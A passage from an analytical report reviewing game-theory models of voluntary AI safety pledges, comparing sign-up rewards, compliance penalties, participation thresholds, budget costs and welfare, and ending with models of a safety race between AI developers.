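Market competition also affects coordination, which falls as m rises because firms that adopt the same technology then lose less by doing so. By another original calculation, the pledge is no longer worth its joining cost once m exceeds about 0.58 in Game 1 and 0.67 in Game 2. Above these values, two firms do better by both choosing the high technology. In simulations of Game 2 with the whole budget spent on compliance, rewards keep coordination high up to an m of about 0.7, while penalties lose their effect above 0.4.

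The method counts only uniform populations, so it probably understates how much firms would coordinate without help in Game 2. In a population where every firm refuses the pledge and prefers the high technology, no two firms choose different technologies. If payoffs alone drove behaviour, a population without pledges would settle at 80% of firms choosing high and 20% choosing low, and about a third of pairs would differ by chance.

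The game is limited as a model of AI safety pledges, which normally ask every signatory to take the same precautions. It better fits an agreement in which one company gives up a lucrative product and the others compensate it, though competition law might forbid companies to divide a market this way. More generally, the compliance incentive has to match the temptation to break the particular agreement, so two pledges that equally benefit those who keep them can need very different amounts of enforcement.

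### Groups of five and a participation threshold

Flores and Han use the public goods game in groups of five, with a contribution cost of 1. Before the game, each player decides whether to sign a pledge. The pledge takes effect if at least τ players sign, where τ is the participation threshold. Players can act differently depending on whether the pledge took effect, which gives the same eight strategies as in Han's model.

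The 10,000 players sit on a square grid. Each has four neighbours, takes part in five overlapping groups and copies only neighbours. Selection is far stronger than in the models above, with a player copying a neighbour more than 99% of the time when the neighbour's total payoff is 0.5 higher. Cooperators can survive on a grid by clustering together, so some cooperation is possible even without a pledge if the multiplication factor r is high enough.

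The institution has a budget of δ per player, or 5δ per group. A share ω rewards signatories that comply, and the rest pays for penalties on signatories that don't. Both parts are incentives to comply, so ω is different from the sign-up share α used so far. Signing itself carries no reward and no cost in this model, which means α is always zero. Flores and Han simulate only all penalties (ω = 0) and all rewards (ω = 1), so their results do not show whether a mixture would work better.

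Without incentives, the pledge makes little difference to cooperation at most thresholds, but it changes which players survive. Only refusers remain when the threshold τ is below 3, and only signatories remain when it is above 3. This is because of NDC players, refusers that defect when a pledge takes effect and contribute when none does. They hardly mattered in the two-player game. If the threshold is low, a few compliers are enough to bring the pledge into force, and NDC players benefit from their contributions while defecting. If the threshold is high, a few NDC players are enough to block the pledge, and the compliers then defect and benefit from the NDC players' contributions.

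At τ = 3, the pledge takes effect in a five-player group of compliers and NDC players if at least three players sign. The compliers then contribute, while the NDC players, who refuse to sign, free-ride. With two or fewer signatories, the NDC players contribute and the compliers free-ride. Each type therefore benefits from being in the minority, and in the simulations the two settle at equal numbers whatever the value of r. This coexistence helps cooperation somewhat when there are no incentives, because players that sometimes withhold their contribution are harder to exploit than players that always contribute.

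Once penalties are added, the threshold matters a great deal. At τ = 1, penalties have no effect, because the surviving players are refusers and no pledge ever takes effect. The improvement is large only at τ = 4 and τ = 5. Raising the penalty eventually stops helping at every threshold, and sooner at low ones.

This pattern arises because players who refuse to sign cannot be penalized. When the threshold is low, defectors can stay outside the pledge and still profit from it. Refusing under a high threshold tends to stop the pledge from taking effect, which leaves nothing to exploit. Players who want to exploit others then have to sign first, which exposes them to the penalty.

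The best threshold depends on the goal. Thresholds of 3 and 4 sustain some cooperation with weaker penalties, but cooperation becomes dominant only when both the threshold and the penalty are high. At τ = 3, cooperation never becomes dominant in the range Flores and Han examined, because NDC players persist and do badly against refusers that always defect. At τ = 5, some cooperation survives even when r is only 1.1, because compliers, false signatories and refusers cycle as they do in the two-player game.

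With rewards, the threshold makes little difference to whether cooperation survives. A player must sign and contribute to get the reward, so the reward offsets what compliers lose to refusers. The exception is τ = 2 with a small reward (δ = 0.1). When r rises above 4, contributing becomes attractive enough for refusers to sustain cooperation among themselves. They displace the compliers, the rewards stop, and cooperation temporarily falls. A larger reward prevents this. Flores and Han prefer rewards when the threshold is low and find rewards and penalties similar when it is high, although penalties have the advantage at τ = 4.

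How the model divides the penalty budget affects how far these results apply elsewhere. Each group's whole budget is split equally among the players who broke the pledge. With δ = 0.19, a lone cheat loses 0.95, but if all five players cheat, each loses only 0.19. At r = 3.6, a player saves 0.28 by not contributing, so the penalty exceeds the saving when up to three players cheat but not when four or five do, which makes enforcement weakest when cheating is most common. A regulator with a fixed staff might well face the same problem, but a fixed fine per offence, as in Han's model, would not weaken as cheating spread.

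### Joining costs and required participation

Signing is free in Flores and Han's model, so the model can't show how high a threshold must be when joining is expensive. *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions*, an earlier paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues, deals with this question. It compares pledges that a central authority arranges with pledges that individual players propose and pay for. In the central version, all signatories share the joining cost ε once the pledge takes effect, and those who then defect pay a fine. There are no sign-up rewards, and imposing the fine costs the authority nothing.

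With groups of five, r = 3, a joining cost of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, a population of 100 consists of compliers 97% of the time when the pledge is arranged centrally. When players propose the pledge themselves, the population consists of proposers only 42% of the time and of various kinds of defectors 45% of the time. Proposers lose ground to players who accept and keep a pledge but leave its cost to others. Central arrangement prevents this free riding by charging every signatory.

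The authors also derive conditions for compliers to be risk-dominant against every rival. The fine must be at least 1 − r/G, which is what a player saves by not contributing (0.4 when r = 3 and G = 5). The joining cost must not exceed a limit that depends on the threshold:

ε ≤ (min{τ, r} + τ − G − 1) / (1/τ + 1/(τ + 1) + … + 1/G)

For groups of five, this original calculation gives the largest joining cost, shared among the signatories, that compliers can bear:

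| Threshold τ | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | impossible | 0 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

At a threshold of τ = 3, compliers can at best tie with NDC players, and only if joining is free. Any joining cost gives NDC players the advantage. Flores and Han found the same balance on the grid, using a different method. In the simulations, compliers are still the most common type at this threshold because plain defectors can invade NDC players. Raising the number of required signatures from four to five more than triples the tolerable joining cost.

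Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, let the threshold evolve as part of the strategy of players who propose pledges. The most successful threshold rises with the joining cost ε, falls as r rises, and hardly depends on the penalty. Once the penalty is large enough to deter cheating, making it larger achieves little, so a funder would have reason to stop adding to penalties and spend the remaining money elsewhere. High joining costs, however, greatly reduce cooperation in this model. With a contribution cost of 1, cooperation drops below half once ε passes roughly 0.25 to 0.3.

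The model also covers pledges that last many rounds, where the proposers must decide how much cheating to tolerate. For r = 3 and a joining cost of 0.25, they can tolerate some broken promises if the pledge lasts fewer than about ten rounds. If it lasts more than about 40 rounds, they do best to stop cooperating and collect compensation as soon as the number of contributors falls below the number of signatories they required at the start.

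Treaties have set very different thresholds for participation. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by at least 55 parties, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11 countries. A convention protecting the north-east Atlantic required every negotiating party to join.

Requiring everybody to sign is risky in large groups, since a single refusal stops the project. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014), in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?*, compare this policy with letting the signatories go ahead and pay to limit what refusers get from the public good. Restriction is better if it is effective and cheap enough, and its advantage grows with group size. By an original calculation from their condition, with r = 3 and a cost of 0.25 for arranging the pledge, completely excluding refusers is worthwhile at a total cost of up to 3.3 in a group of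 five and up to 10.3 in a group of twenty. If refusers can't be restricted at all, requiring everybody to sign is always better.

For AI developers, restriction might mean sharing security warnings or test results only with signatories. The public trust that follows from fewer accidents would be much harder to withhold from non-signatories.

### Can a threshold replace paid sign-up?

A threshold costs the institution nothing, so a funder with little money has good reason to ask whether it could do the work of a sign-up reward. None of these models tests the two together. But it is easy to add a payment p to the central-authority model, given to every signatory whether or not the pledge takes effect, and to repeat the risk-dominance test. In this original extension, r is 3, the shared joining cost is 2, and the institution sets aside 0.4 per player for the smallest sufficient penalty, at a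 cost of 1 for each unit of penalty:

| Threshold τ | Sign-up reward needed | Smallest per-capita budget u | Sign-up share α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.71 | 2.11 | 81% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 70% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 44% |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% |

In this example, a high threshold removes the need for a sign-up reward and cuts the necessary budget by about four-fifths. This is because most of the sign-up money at low thresholds goes to making signing up more attractive than free-riding, and a high threshold makes free-riding on the pledge difficult.

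But a threshold can't make an unprofitable pledge profitable. When all five players sign and comply, each gains 2 before paying to join. If joining costs each player more than 2, they are better off without the pledge, and even a threshold of 5 needs a sign-up payment. Similarly, Han's two-player game requires both players to sign, and penalty schemes still need sign-up money when joining is expensive.

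High thresholds are also easy to miss. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of refusing, all five developers in a group sign only 59% of the time, and all ten in a larger group sign 35% of the time. At least four out of five sign 92% of the time, but a threshold of 4 lets one developer free-ride. In the central-authority model with r = 3 and a joining cost of 0.5, a player earns 1.9 in a group of five signatories and 2.4 by staying out while the other four go ahead. If payoffs alone drove behaviour, a population of compliers and plain refusers would settle at about 9% refusers, and the pledge would take effect in about 93% of groups. The method that produced the 97% figure leaves out such mixed populations, as it does in the two-player model.

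The first signatory gains nothing from a threshold either. It pays no joining cost until enough others have signed, so it loses nothing by signing first, but it has no reason to do so. In the models, enough developers eventually sign by chance. A sign-up reward gives the first developer a reason to sign at once, so it may be worth funding even where the table shows zero. Paying the reward only when the threshold is reached would avoid spending money on failed pledges, but each payment would have to be 0.52 instead of 0.31 at τ = 3.

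Signatures can also overstate participation. Song and Han found that players who can leave after signing often do. In a group, such players would help the pledge reach its threshold and then contribute nothing. None of the group models includes this possibility.

The published models cover these parts of the problem:

| Model | Sign-up reward | Joining cost | Threshold below full participation | Fixed incentive budget |
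|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player donation game | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Technology choice | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Groups on a grid | no | no | yes | yes, for compliance only |
| Centrally arranged group pledge | no | yes | yes | no |
| Group pledge proposed by players | no | yes | yes | no |

No row has all four. The missing model is a group game in which joining is costly and one budget pays for both sign-up and compliance, with α and τ varied together. The extension above covers only the pairwise conditions of that model, and only for penalties that always reach the offender. It gives no long-run shares of compliance, and it does not cover compliance rewards or developers of different sizes, where one refusal matters more than another.

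## What rewards and penalties cost the institution

Models of a divided budget compare rewards and penalties that draw on the same amount of money, but an institution rarely spends the same amount on both. Suppose ten developers have signed a pledge and eight of them keep it. Rewarding every complier with 1 unit costs 8 units. Penalising every violator by 1 unit costs 2, if each unit of penalty costs the institution a unit to impose. When all ten comply, the rewards cost 10 and the penalties cost nothing. When only two comply, the rewards are the cheaper instrument, at 2 units against 8. (Checking who complied costs money in every case, and the formulas in this section leave it out.)

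### Money held and money spent

In Han's two-player model, a penalty scheme never needs a smaller budget than a reward scheme. But while everyone complies, the institution spends only the sign-up part of a penalty budget and keeps the rest in reserve. The next table is an original calculation from the risk-dominance conditions for b = 2 and c = 1. It gives the smallest sufficient amounts per player in an encounter between two compliers:

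| Joining cost ε | Penalty scheme: spent | Penalty scheme: held in reserve | Reward scheme: spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

At a joining cost of 4, the institution must hold 1.5 units per player to run a penalty scheme but spends only 0.5. For a reward scheme, it must hold 1 unit per player and spends all of it. A funder that must return unspent money at the end of the year would therefore see little benefit from penalties, while one that can carry its reserve forward might run a penalty scheme for half the cost of a reward scheme.

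The saving from penalties depends on how secure compliance has to be. If compliers must also hold out against a refuser when nearly everyone complies, the sign-up reward at ε = 4 has to exceed 1, and both schemes then cost the same. They also cost the same when ε is above 4, but penalties remain cheaper when it is below 4.

Han's finding that rewards promote cooperation better than penalties therefore applies to equal budgets. In the three-strategy example with u = 2 and ε = 4, rewards without sign-up money produced compliance 99% of the time and would cost about 2 units per player per encounter. Penalties with α = 0.4 produced compliance 89% of the time and would cost between 0.7 and 0.9 units.

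### The cost formulas

Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, give general formulas for a population of N players of whom j cooperate. The institution wants to change each targeted player's payoff by θ. The efficiency ratios e_R and e_P are the payoff changes that one unit of spending buys through rewards and penalties. The cost of one round of incentives is then

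- for rewards: **jθ / e_R**
- for penalties: **(N − j)θ / e_P**
- for a mixed policy: whichever of the two is smaller at the time

The mixed policy rewards cooperators until their share of the population reaches e_R / (e_R + e_P) and penalises defectors above that point. If rewards and penalties are equally efficient, the policy switches at 50%. If each unit spent changes payoffs by 1.5 through penalties but by 1 through rewards, it switches at 40%. The cost of a round never exceeds Nθ / (e_R + e_P), which is half the cost of rewarding everyone when e_R and e_P are both 1.

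They also derive the smallest incentive that keeps the population cooperating for a share ω of the time in the long run:

θ₀ = D + ln(ω / (1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1))

Here D is how much more defectors earn than cooperators on average. In the donation game, it equals c + b/(N − 1). With b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1, reaching 90% cooperation requires an incentive of 1.24 in a population of 100 and 3.66 in a population of 10.

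The smallest sufficient incentive is not always the cheapest. A larger one costs more per round, but it may bring the population to cooperation in fewer rounds. Duong and colleagues add up spending from the moment a new behaviour appears until it dies out or takes over. They derive the totals for rewards when selection is very weak or very strong. The table below applies their formulas to a donation game with 100 players, very strong selection and efficiency ratios of 1. The penalty column is an original calculation by the same method:

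| Incentive | Long-run cooperation | Total cost of rewards | Total cost of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below D | about 0% | 101θ | 10,000θ |
| Equal to D | 50% | 51,774θ | 51,774θ |
| Just above D | about 100% | 10,000θ | 101θ |

When the incentive is just above D, a lone defector takes about 101 steps on average to copy a cooperator. At each step, rewards go to 99 cooperators, whereas penalties apply to only one defector. When the incentive is just below D, the institution keeps penalising 99 defectors who have no reason to change. A penalty slightly below D therefore costs about a hundred times as much as one slightly above it, so an institution that reduces penalties to save money may spend more.

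Duong and colleagues find in simulations that the cost in the prisoner's dilemma rises, falls and rises again as the incentive grows, provided selection is strong. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, the cost peaks and then drops sharply because a cooperative majority needs little further incentive. In the hawk–dove game, where aggressive and peaceful players tend to coexist, the cost of rewards keeps rising. Where the cost can fall, they search numerically for the cheapest incentive.

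These totals cover only the periods in which both behaviours are present. If an institution keeps rewarding a population in which everybody cooperates, it pays Nθ / e_R every round for as long as cooperation lasts. The formulas omit this cost, which could easily be the largest one for a pledge with yearly compliance rewards.

### First carrot, then stick

Chen and colleagues fix the budget instead of the incentive and find nearly the same switch from rewards to penalties. Their institution has 5δ to spend on each group of five, which it can share among the cooperators or use to penalise the defectors. When there are few cooperators, a reward fund gives each of them a large payment, while a penalty fund is spread thinly over many defectors. The opposite is true when there are few defectors. Chen and colleagues quote the sociologist Pamela Oliver's example of an arts fund that needs donations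 from only 5% of the public. The fund can easily print the donors' names in a programme, but it would be silly to try to punish the other 95%.

Splitting the budget between rewards and penalties at the same time is never better than spending it all on one of them, because the defector's advantage is a linear function of the share spent on rewards. The best policy is to spend everything on rewards until the proportion of cooperators reaches a threshold, then everything on penalties. The threshold does not depend on the size of the budget or on how productive the public good is. For groups of five, an original calculation from the model's payoffs puts it at 38% instead of 50% if penalties are 1.5 times as efficient as rewards.

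The gain is considerable. For groups of five with r = 2 and c = 1, the same payoffs give these minimum per-capita budgets in a very large population:

| Policy | To spread cooperation from a few cooperators to everyone | To protect full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Penalties only | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Rewards, then penalties | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The advantage also appears when players sit on a grid and copy only their neighbours. At a budget of 0.22, rewards alone left cooperators in scattered clusters, whereas the combined policy reached full cooperation. Rewards built the clusters, and penalties then helped them expand. The policy worked better when the institution responded to the number of cooperators in each neighbourhood rather than the average for the whole population.

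Chen and colleagues also find that rewards cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as penalties when the aim is to restore full cooperation after one player defects. This ratio grows with the size of the population, which is 10,000 players in their model. Under strong selection, the formulas of Duong and colleagues give a ratio of 9 for a population of ten. Using the cheaper instrument throughout cuts the cost of converting a population of defectors by 73% with 100 players but only 54% with ten, according to another original calculation.

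A funder following this policy would divide its budget over time as well as between rewards and penalties. The switch from rewards to penalties depends on the number of cooperators, not on a date, so the funder would return to rewards if compliance fell below the threshold again. The model's players do not look ahead, but a real company that expected rewards to end once half the industry complied might demand a longer contract.

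Applied to a pledge, this policy would reward compliance rather than signing up. Paying sign-up rewards first would increase signatures but not necessarily compliance.

Replacing compliance rewards with penalties once everyone complies is also risky in a voluntary pledge, because developers can escape the penalties by refusing to sign. In Han's game with b = 2, c = 1 and a joining cost of 1, two compliers still earn 0.5 each without rewards, so they have reason to stay. With a joining cost of 4, each would lose 1 without rewards, while refusers earn 0, so refusal spreads once the rewards stop.

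With the same payoffs, whether a sign-up reward can be temporary depends on the joining cost. At a joining cost of 1, the funder can stop paying the reward once most developers have signed, then spend the whole budget on compliance. At a joining cost of 4, the funder has to keep paying compliers something for as long as the pledge lasts.

### When players may decline to enter

Sasaki's finding that weaker penalties suffice when players can stay out builds on a 2012 paper by Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*. In its public goods game, n players can each pay an entry fee g to take part, or decline and get 0. Those who enter may contribute c, which is multiplied by r and shared among the other participants. The institution has a budget of I per participant and divides all of it among the contributors as rewards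 or among the defectors as penalties.

The budget needed for full cooperation depends on whether entry is optional:

| | Compulsory entry | Optional entry |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties, if nearly everyone already cooperates | c/n | c/n |
| Penalties, from any starting point | c | c/n |
| Rewards, from any starting point | c | c |

With groups of five and c = 1, optional entry reduces the necessary penalty budget from 1 per player to 0.2. This is enough because a lone defector in a full group receives the entire group's penalty budget, nI, and saves only c by not contributing. The institution therefore needs a reserve large enough to punish one defector per group fully, whereas in Han's model it must be able to penalise every signatory.

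A small reserve fails under compulsory entry when everybody defects, because each defector then bears only a small part of the penalty. With r = 3, g = 0.5 and I = 0.25, each player in a group of five defectors earns −0.75. A player who switches to contributing avoids the penalty but earns −1.5, so nobody switches. By this report's own calculation from the paper's formula, about 89% of the population would have to be contributing initially for cooperation to spread.

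With optional entry, players can avoid the −0.75 by staying out, and defectors gradually disappear. When almost nobody takes part, a few contributors who meet earn 1.5 each, and others start to copy them. Defectors may then return, because the penalty fund in a pair is only 0.5 and defecting still earns more than contributing. Cooperation can collapse several times this way. But once contributors fill whole groups, a lone defector earns 1.25 against their 1.5 and can no longer invade. Sasaki and colleagues warn that the population may swing violently between contributing, defecting and staying out before it settles.

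The result holds whether the institution splits penalties equally among defectors or punishes only one as an example. It also holds if punishing each defector takes time or if individual penalties are capped, as long as each defector's expected penalty falls as the number of defectors rises and the penalty is large enough to deter the first defector.

Optional entry helps rewards much less than it helps penalties. A lone contributor among defectors collects the whole reward fund, so rewards can already get cooperation started among defectors. Rewards are weak when many players contribute, because they share the fund and a defector gives up only a small payment. Optional entry does not change that. Sasaki, who classified every possible outcome of the game, showed that optional entry can even destroy cooperation when rewards are small. In the example with r = 3 and g = 0.5, rewards between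 0.2 and about 0.28 sustain some cooperation if entry is compulsory, but everyone eventually leaves if it is optional.

By contrast, in an experiment reported in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, Bravo and Squazzoni (2013) found that punishment raised cooperation more than rewards did when each was used alone, but rewards had the stronger effect when participation was voluntary. They suggest that combining rewards with the option to leave leads people to expect better behaviour from others. The model could not have produced this effect because its players only copy higher earners and have no such expectations.

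This weakens the case for paying for sign-up for some pledges. If a pledge is profitable for those who keep it and outsiders get nothing from it, the model suggests leaving developers free to refuse and spending the money on penalties. A sign-up reward could even do harm. In the example, paying more than 0.75 to everyone who enters would make a group of defectors better off than players who stay out, so the defectors would have no reason to leave and the population would remain stuck in defection.

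The argument fails if either condition is missing. When the entry fee exceeds (r − 1)c, nobody joins a penalty scheme, however large the penalties are. In Han's model, this is the kind of unprofitable pledge that needs sign-up rewards as well as penalties.

The condition that outsiders get nothing is harder to meet. In the example, a defector inside the group would get 3 from the public good and a contributor earns 1.5, so staying out is better than contributing if an outsider receives more than half of what a defector would get. Penalties cannot correct this, because outsiders never incur them. The funder would have to pay contributors to stay or withhold more of the benefit from outsiders. Withholding it is hard when the benefit is public trust in the whole industry.

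### Cooperation and welfare

Least-cost models take a target level of cooperation as given. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 instead looked for the incentive that maximises social welfare, defined as the total payoff of all players minus the institution's spending. This measure reverses the ranking in the opening example, putting rewards ahead of penalties. With b = 2 and c = 1, eight cooperators among ten players produce a total payoff of 8. If efficiency is 1, rewards transfer 8 units from the institution to the players, so welfare stays at 8. Penalties cost the institution 2 and the violators another 2, so welfare falls to 4.

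This calculation counts a penalty as a pure loss, which would fit a suspension or bad publicity. If the institution collected the 2 units as fines, they would also be a transfer, and welfare would be 6.

*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) compares rewards that add different amounts to payoffs per unit spent. When a unit of spending adds exactly 1, a single reward level maximises welfare, and in the paper's simulations it also produces high cooperation. When a unit adds less than 1, the best reward is zero under weak selection and positive under stronger selection. When it adds more than 1, welfare rises without limit as rewards grow, because every payment is assumed to create value. This last result does not justify unlimited spending, since the model leaves out where the money comes from and how else it could be used.

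In a simulation of 10,000 players on a grid, the institution rewarded cooperators only while their number was below a threshold. With thresholds between 90% and 100% of the population, the reward that minimised the institution's spending often did not give the highest welfare, even at similar levels of cooperation.

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* extends the analysis to penalties. Its main theorems show that the best incentive is either zero or close to the amount that exactly offsets the defector's advantage D, and that it moves closer to that amount as selection becomes stronger. The best penalty is often zero, and the simulations used a benefit 25 times the cost of cooperating to obtain a positive one.

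Another theorem compares rewards and penalties that change payoffs by the same amount. If both are equally efficient, rewards give higher welfare at every level, provided that

efficiency ≥ (N − 2) / (N + 2(N − 1)H)

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). This comes to 0.09 for 100 players and 0.13 for ten. On this measure, rewards win unless almost nine-tenths of the money is lost on the way.

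Like the cost totals, though, this measure counts welfare only while cooperators and defectors are both present, which is a flaw that matters for pledges. A policy that quickly brings about full cooperation gets no credit for the cooperation that follows. For 100 players and rewards with an efficiency of 1, a calculation made for this report from the published formula puts the highest welfare at about 97% long-run cooperation. An incentive that produces only 50% cooperation scores 0.5% below that maximum, while one that makes cooperation practically certain scores 41% below it, even though rewards at this efficiency waste nothing.

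Average welfare over the long run, including the periods of full cooperation, gives a different picture. The next table is an original calculation for the donation game with b = 2, c = 1, N = 100 and β = 0.1. A unit of spending changes payoffs by 0.8 under either scheme, and new behaviours appear rarely:

| Incentive θ | Long-run cooperation | Welfare per player, rewards | Welfare per player, penalties |
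|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.01 | −1.11 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.34 | −0.79 |
| 1.25 | 91% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 1.35 | 96% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The conflict between maximizing cooperation and maximizing welfare is clearest with rewards. Welfare is highest at a reward of about 1.35, where cooperation is 96%. Raising the reward to 2 increases cooperation by almost four percentage points but reduces welfare by a fifth, because the institution pays more to players who were already cooperating.

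Small penalties are much worse than none, because they hurt defectors without changing what they do. Large penalties come close to the best possible result because the institution hardly ever has to impose them. This holds only if the institution never misjudges who defected. If it wrongly penalised 5% of cooperators, a penalty of 2 would reduce welfare by about 0.23 per player, and a larger penalty would reduce it further.

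Rewards do better in the published theorems partly because the theorems include only the costs of the transition to cooperation, not the costs afterwards. A funder's choice depends on how long it expects compliance to last once the pledge has succeeded. Rewards do less damage over a short period with much cheating, but credible penalties are cheaper for everyone over a long period of stable compliance.

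### Who pays into the budget

All of these models simply give the institution its budget. When players have to pay for enforcement themselves, they face a second dilemma like the first. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* notes that punishing free-riders is itself a public good. Everyone gains if someone does it, but each player would rather others paid. A common remedy is pool punishment, which *Social dilemma for 30 years* describes as a fund that willing players pay into and that covers penalties when needed. But players can free-ride on the fund too.

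An institution can also support players who enforce cooperation at their own expense. In their 2026 model, Nguyen and colleagues found that rewarding these enforcers substantially improved both cooperation and welfare, whereas paying ordinary cooperators had little effect. Peer punishment increased cooperation most, while peer rewards were better for welfare. Penalising the enforcers, perhaps because the institution regarded them as vigilantes, reduced both cooperation and welfare. A consortium might apply this by paying developers or outside researchers who report broken pledges, but it would still need funding.

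If the institution can tax everyone equally, raising the money does not change behaviour, because the difference between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs stays the same. Chen and colleagues confirmed this for a poll tax. A government could tax all AI developers this way, including those that refuse the pledge, but a voluntary consortium usually cannot.

In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, the institution charges an entry fee and excludes anyone who does not pay, so no participant can free-ride on the fund. They report that making participants pay for the penalty system has little effect on the outcome unless the fee is unreasonably large. In their example, full cooperation is worth 1.5 to each participant, and paying for a fund just above the minimum of 0.2 leaves each with nearly 1.3.

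A fee matters more when a pledge yields a small surplus. In Han's game with a joining cost of 1, each of two compliers gains 0.5. Charging each a fee of 1 for the penalty reserve would leave both worse off than refusers, so the institution would need sign-up rewards to offset its own fee.

Refunding unused money avoids this. Suppose each signatory leaves a deposit of 1.1 and gets it back if it keeps the pledge. A complier's payoff is unchanged, while a violator loses 1.1 to save 1. The funder then needs no penalty reserve and can spend its whole budget on sign-up rewards and monitoring. But like other penalties on signatories, the deposit does not attract developers that refuse to sign, and it may put off developers that do not trust the institution to judge them fairly.

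## Safety pledges in models of an AI race

In the donation and public goods games, a developer that breaks a pledge saves the cost of a precaution. A company that skips safety work may gain much more, because it improves its chance of beating its rivals to market. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled this gain in 2020, and Han and colleagues later added a voluntary safety pledge to the model.

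### Speed, prize and disaster

Two developers race towards a breakthrough over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost c per round for precautions and moves at speed 1, so it needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1. In each round, the two share market income b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. However, an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and the probability of this disaster is the model's risk.

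The figures in the pledge paper mostly use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. The row developer's average payoffs per round are then:

| | Other safe | Other unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − risk) | 77 × (1 − risk) |

Two safe developers each get half the prize after 100 rounds, which is worth 50 per round, plus 1 per round from the market after paying for precautions. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which is worth 150 per round, plus 2.4 per round from the market. The prize is so large that b and c hardly matter.

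Ignoring b and c gives two boundaries. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/s. Safe development risk-dominates unsafe development when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these are 0.33 and 0.78:

| Risk | Better for the two developers together | Spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | safe | unsafe |
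| Above 0.78 | safe | safe |

In this model, intervention is needed only in the middle region, the dilemma zone. In the region above it, the danger alone makes developers careful, although this upper region disappears as the number of competitors grows. In the region below it, Han and colleagues regard unsafe development as beneficial innovation, because the benefit of extra speed outweighs the harm from occasional disasters.

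A developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind an unsafe rival in that first safe round and never catches up. This strategy therefore doesn't work here, although it sustains cooperation in many repeated games.

### Why the pledge spares refusers

An institution could simply slow down every unsafe developer. Suppose the risk is 0.2 and the institution cuts unsafe developers' speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. They now lose to safe rivals, and two of them racing each other earn only 21.6 each, so safe development takes over. Each developer then earns 51 per round. If everyone had been unsafe and the institution had left them alone, each would have earned 61.6. This is what Han and colleagues mean by over-regulation. (The payoffs in this example, and in the others below unless a source is named, are original calculations from the published payoff table.)

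Their alternative is a pledge that takes effect only if both developers sign. Compliers, false signatories and refusers behave as in Han's two-player model, with safe development in place of cooperation. The model also includes safe non-signatories, who always develop safely, and punishing compliers, who slow down false signatories but lose some speed themselves.

Developers that keep the pledge and punish those that break it appear only in the version where developers must enforce the pledge themselves. In the other version, an institution slows down developers that sign and then break the pledge, whenever both developers have signed. Neither version penalizes developers that refuse to sign.

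At a risk of 0.2, refusers earn 61.6 against each other and compliers earn 51, so the population drifts away from the pledge and innovation continues. At 0.6, two refusers earn only 30.8 each. A refuser earns the same against a complier, because the complier stops being careful when no pledge takes effect. Signing therefore gives the higher payoff at this risk. Since developers decide for themselves whether to join, the regulator does not have to estimate the risk.

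In the simulations, refusers dominated at low risk, compliers who punish at intermediate risk, and safe non-signatories at high risk. The pledge reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without suppressing it at low risk. Institutional penalties gave similar results, though smaller penalties worked less well in the dilemma zone.

A small change in the size of a penalty can have a large effect, because a small change in speed can change the winner. At a risk of 0.6, a false signatory facing a complier earns about 61 per round without a penalty. If a penalty cuts its speed by slightly less than 0.5, the false signatory stays ahead and compliers do not become risk-dominant. With a cut slightly above 0.5, the complier wins the prize and the false signatory earns less than 2 per round.

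In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) had already studied rewards and penalties in the same race without a pledge. Safe developers could slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, but they slowed themselves by doing either. Penalties usually reduced unsafe development more than rewards did in the dilemma zone, and could work even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. But efficient penalties, unlike rewards, also suppressed unsafe development when the risk was low.

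Rewards had a different weakness, which is that safe developers can accept them without giving any. If a reward adds 3 to a safe rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, developers who give rewards beat unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 0.44, but safe developers who only accept rewards do better still. Givers therefore remain rare, although they help safe development spread. The paper recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high. A pledge makes that choice less pressing because it lets penalties work in the dilemma zone while developers who prefer to take risks stay out of the pledge.

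### Adding a budget to the race

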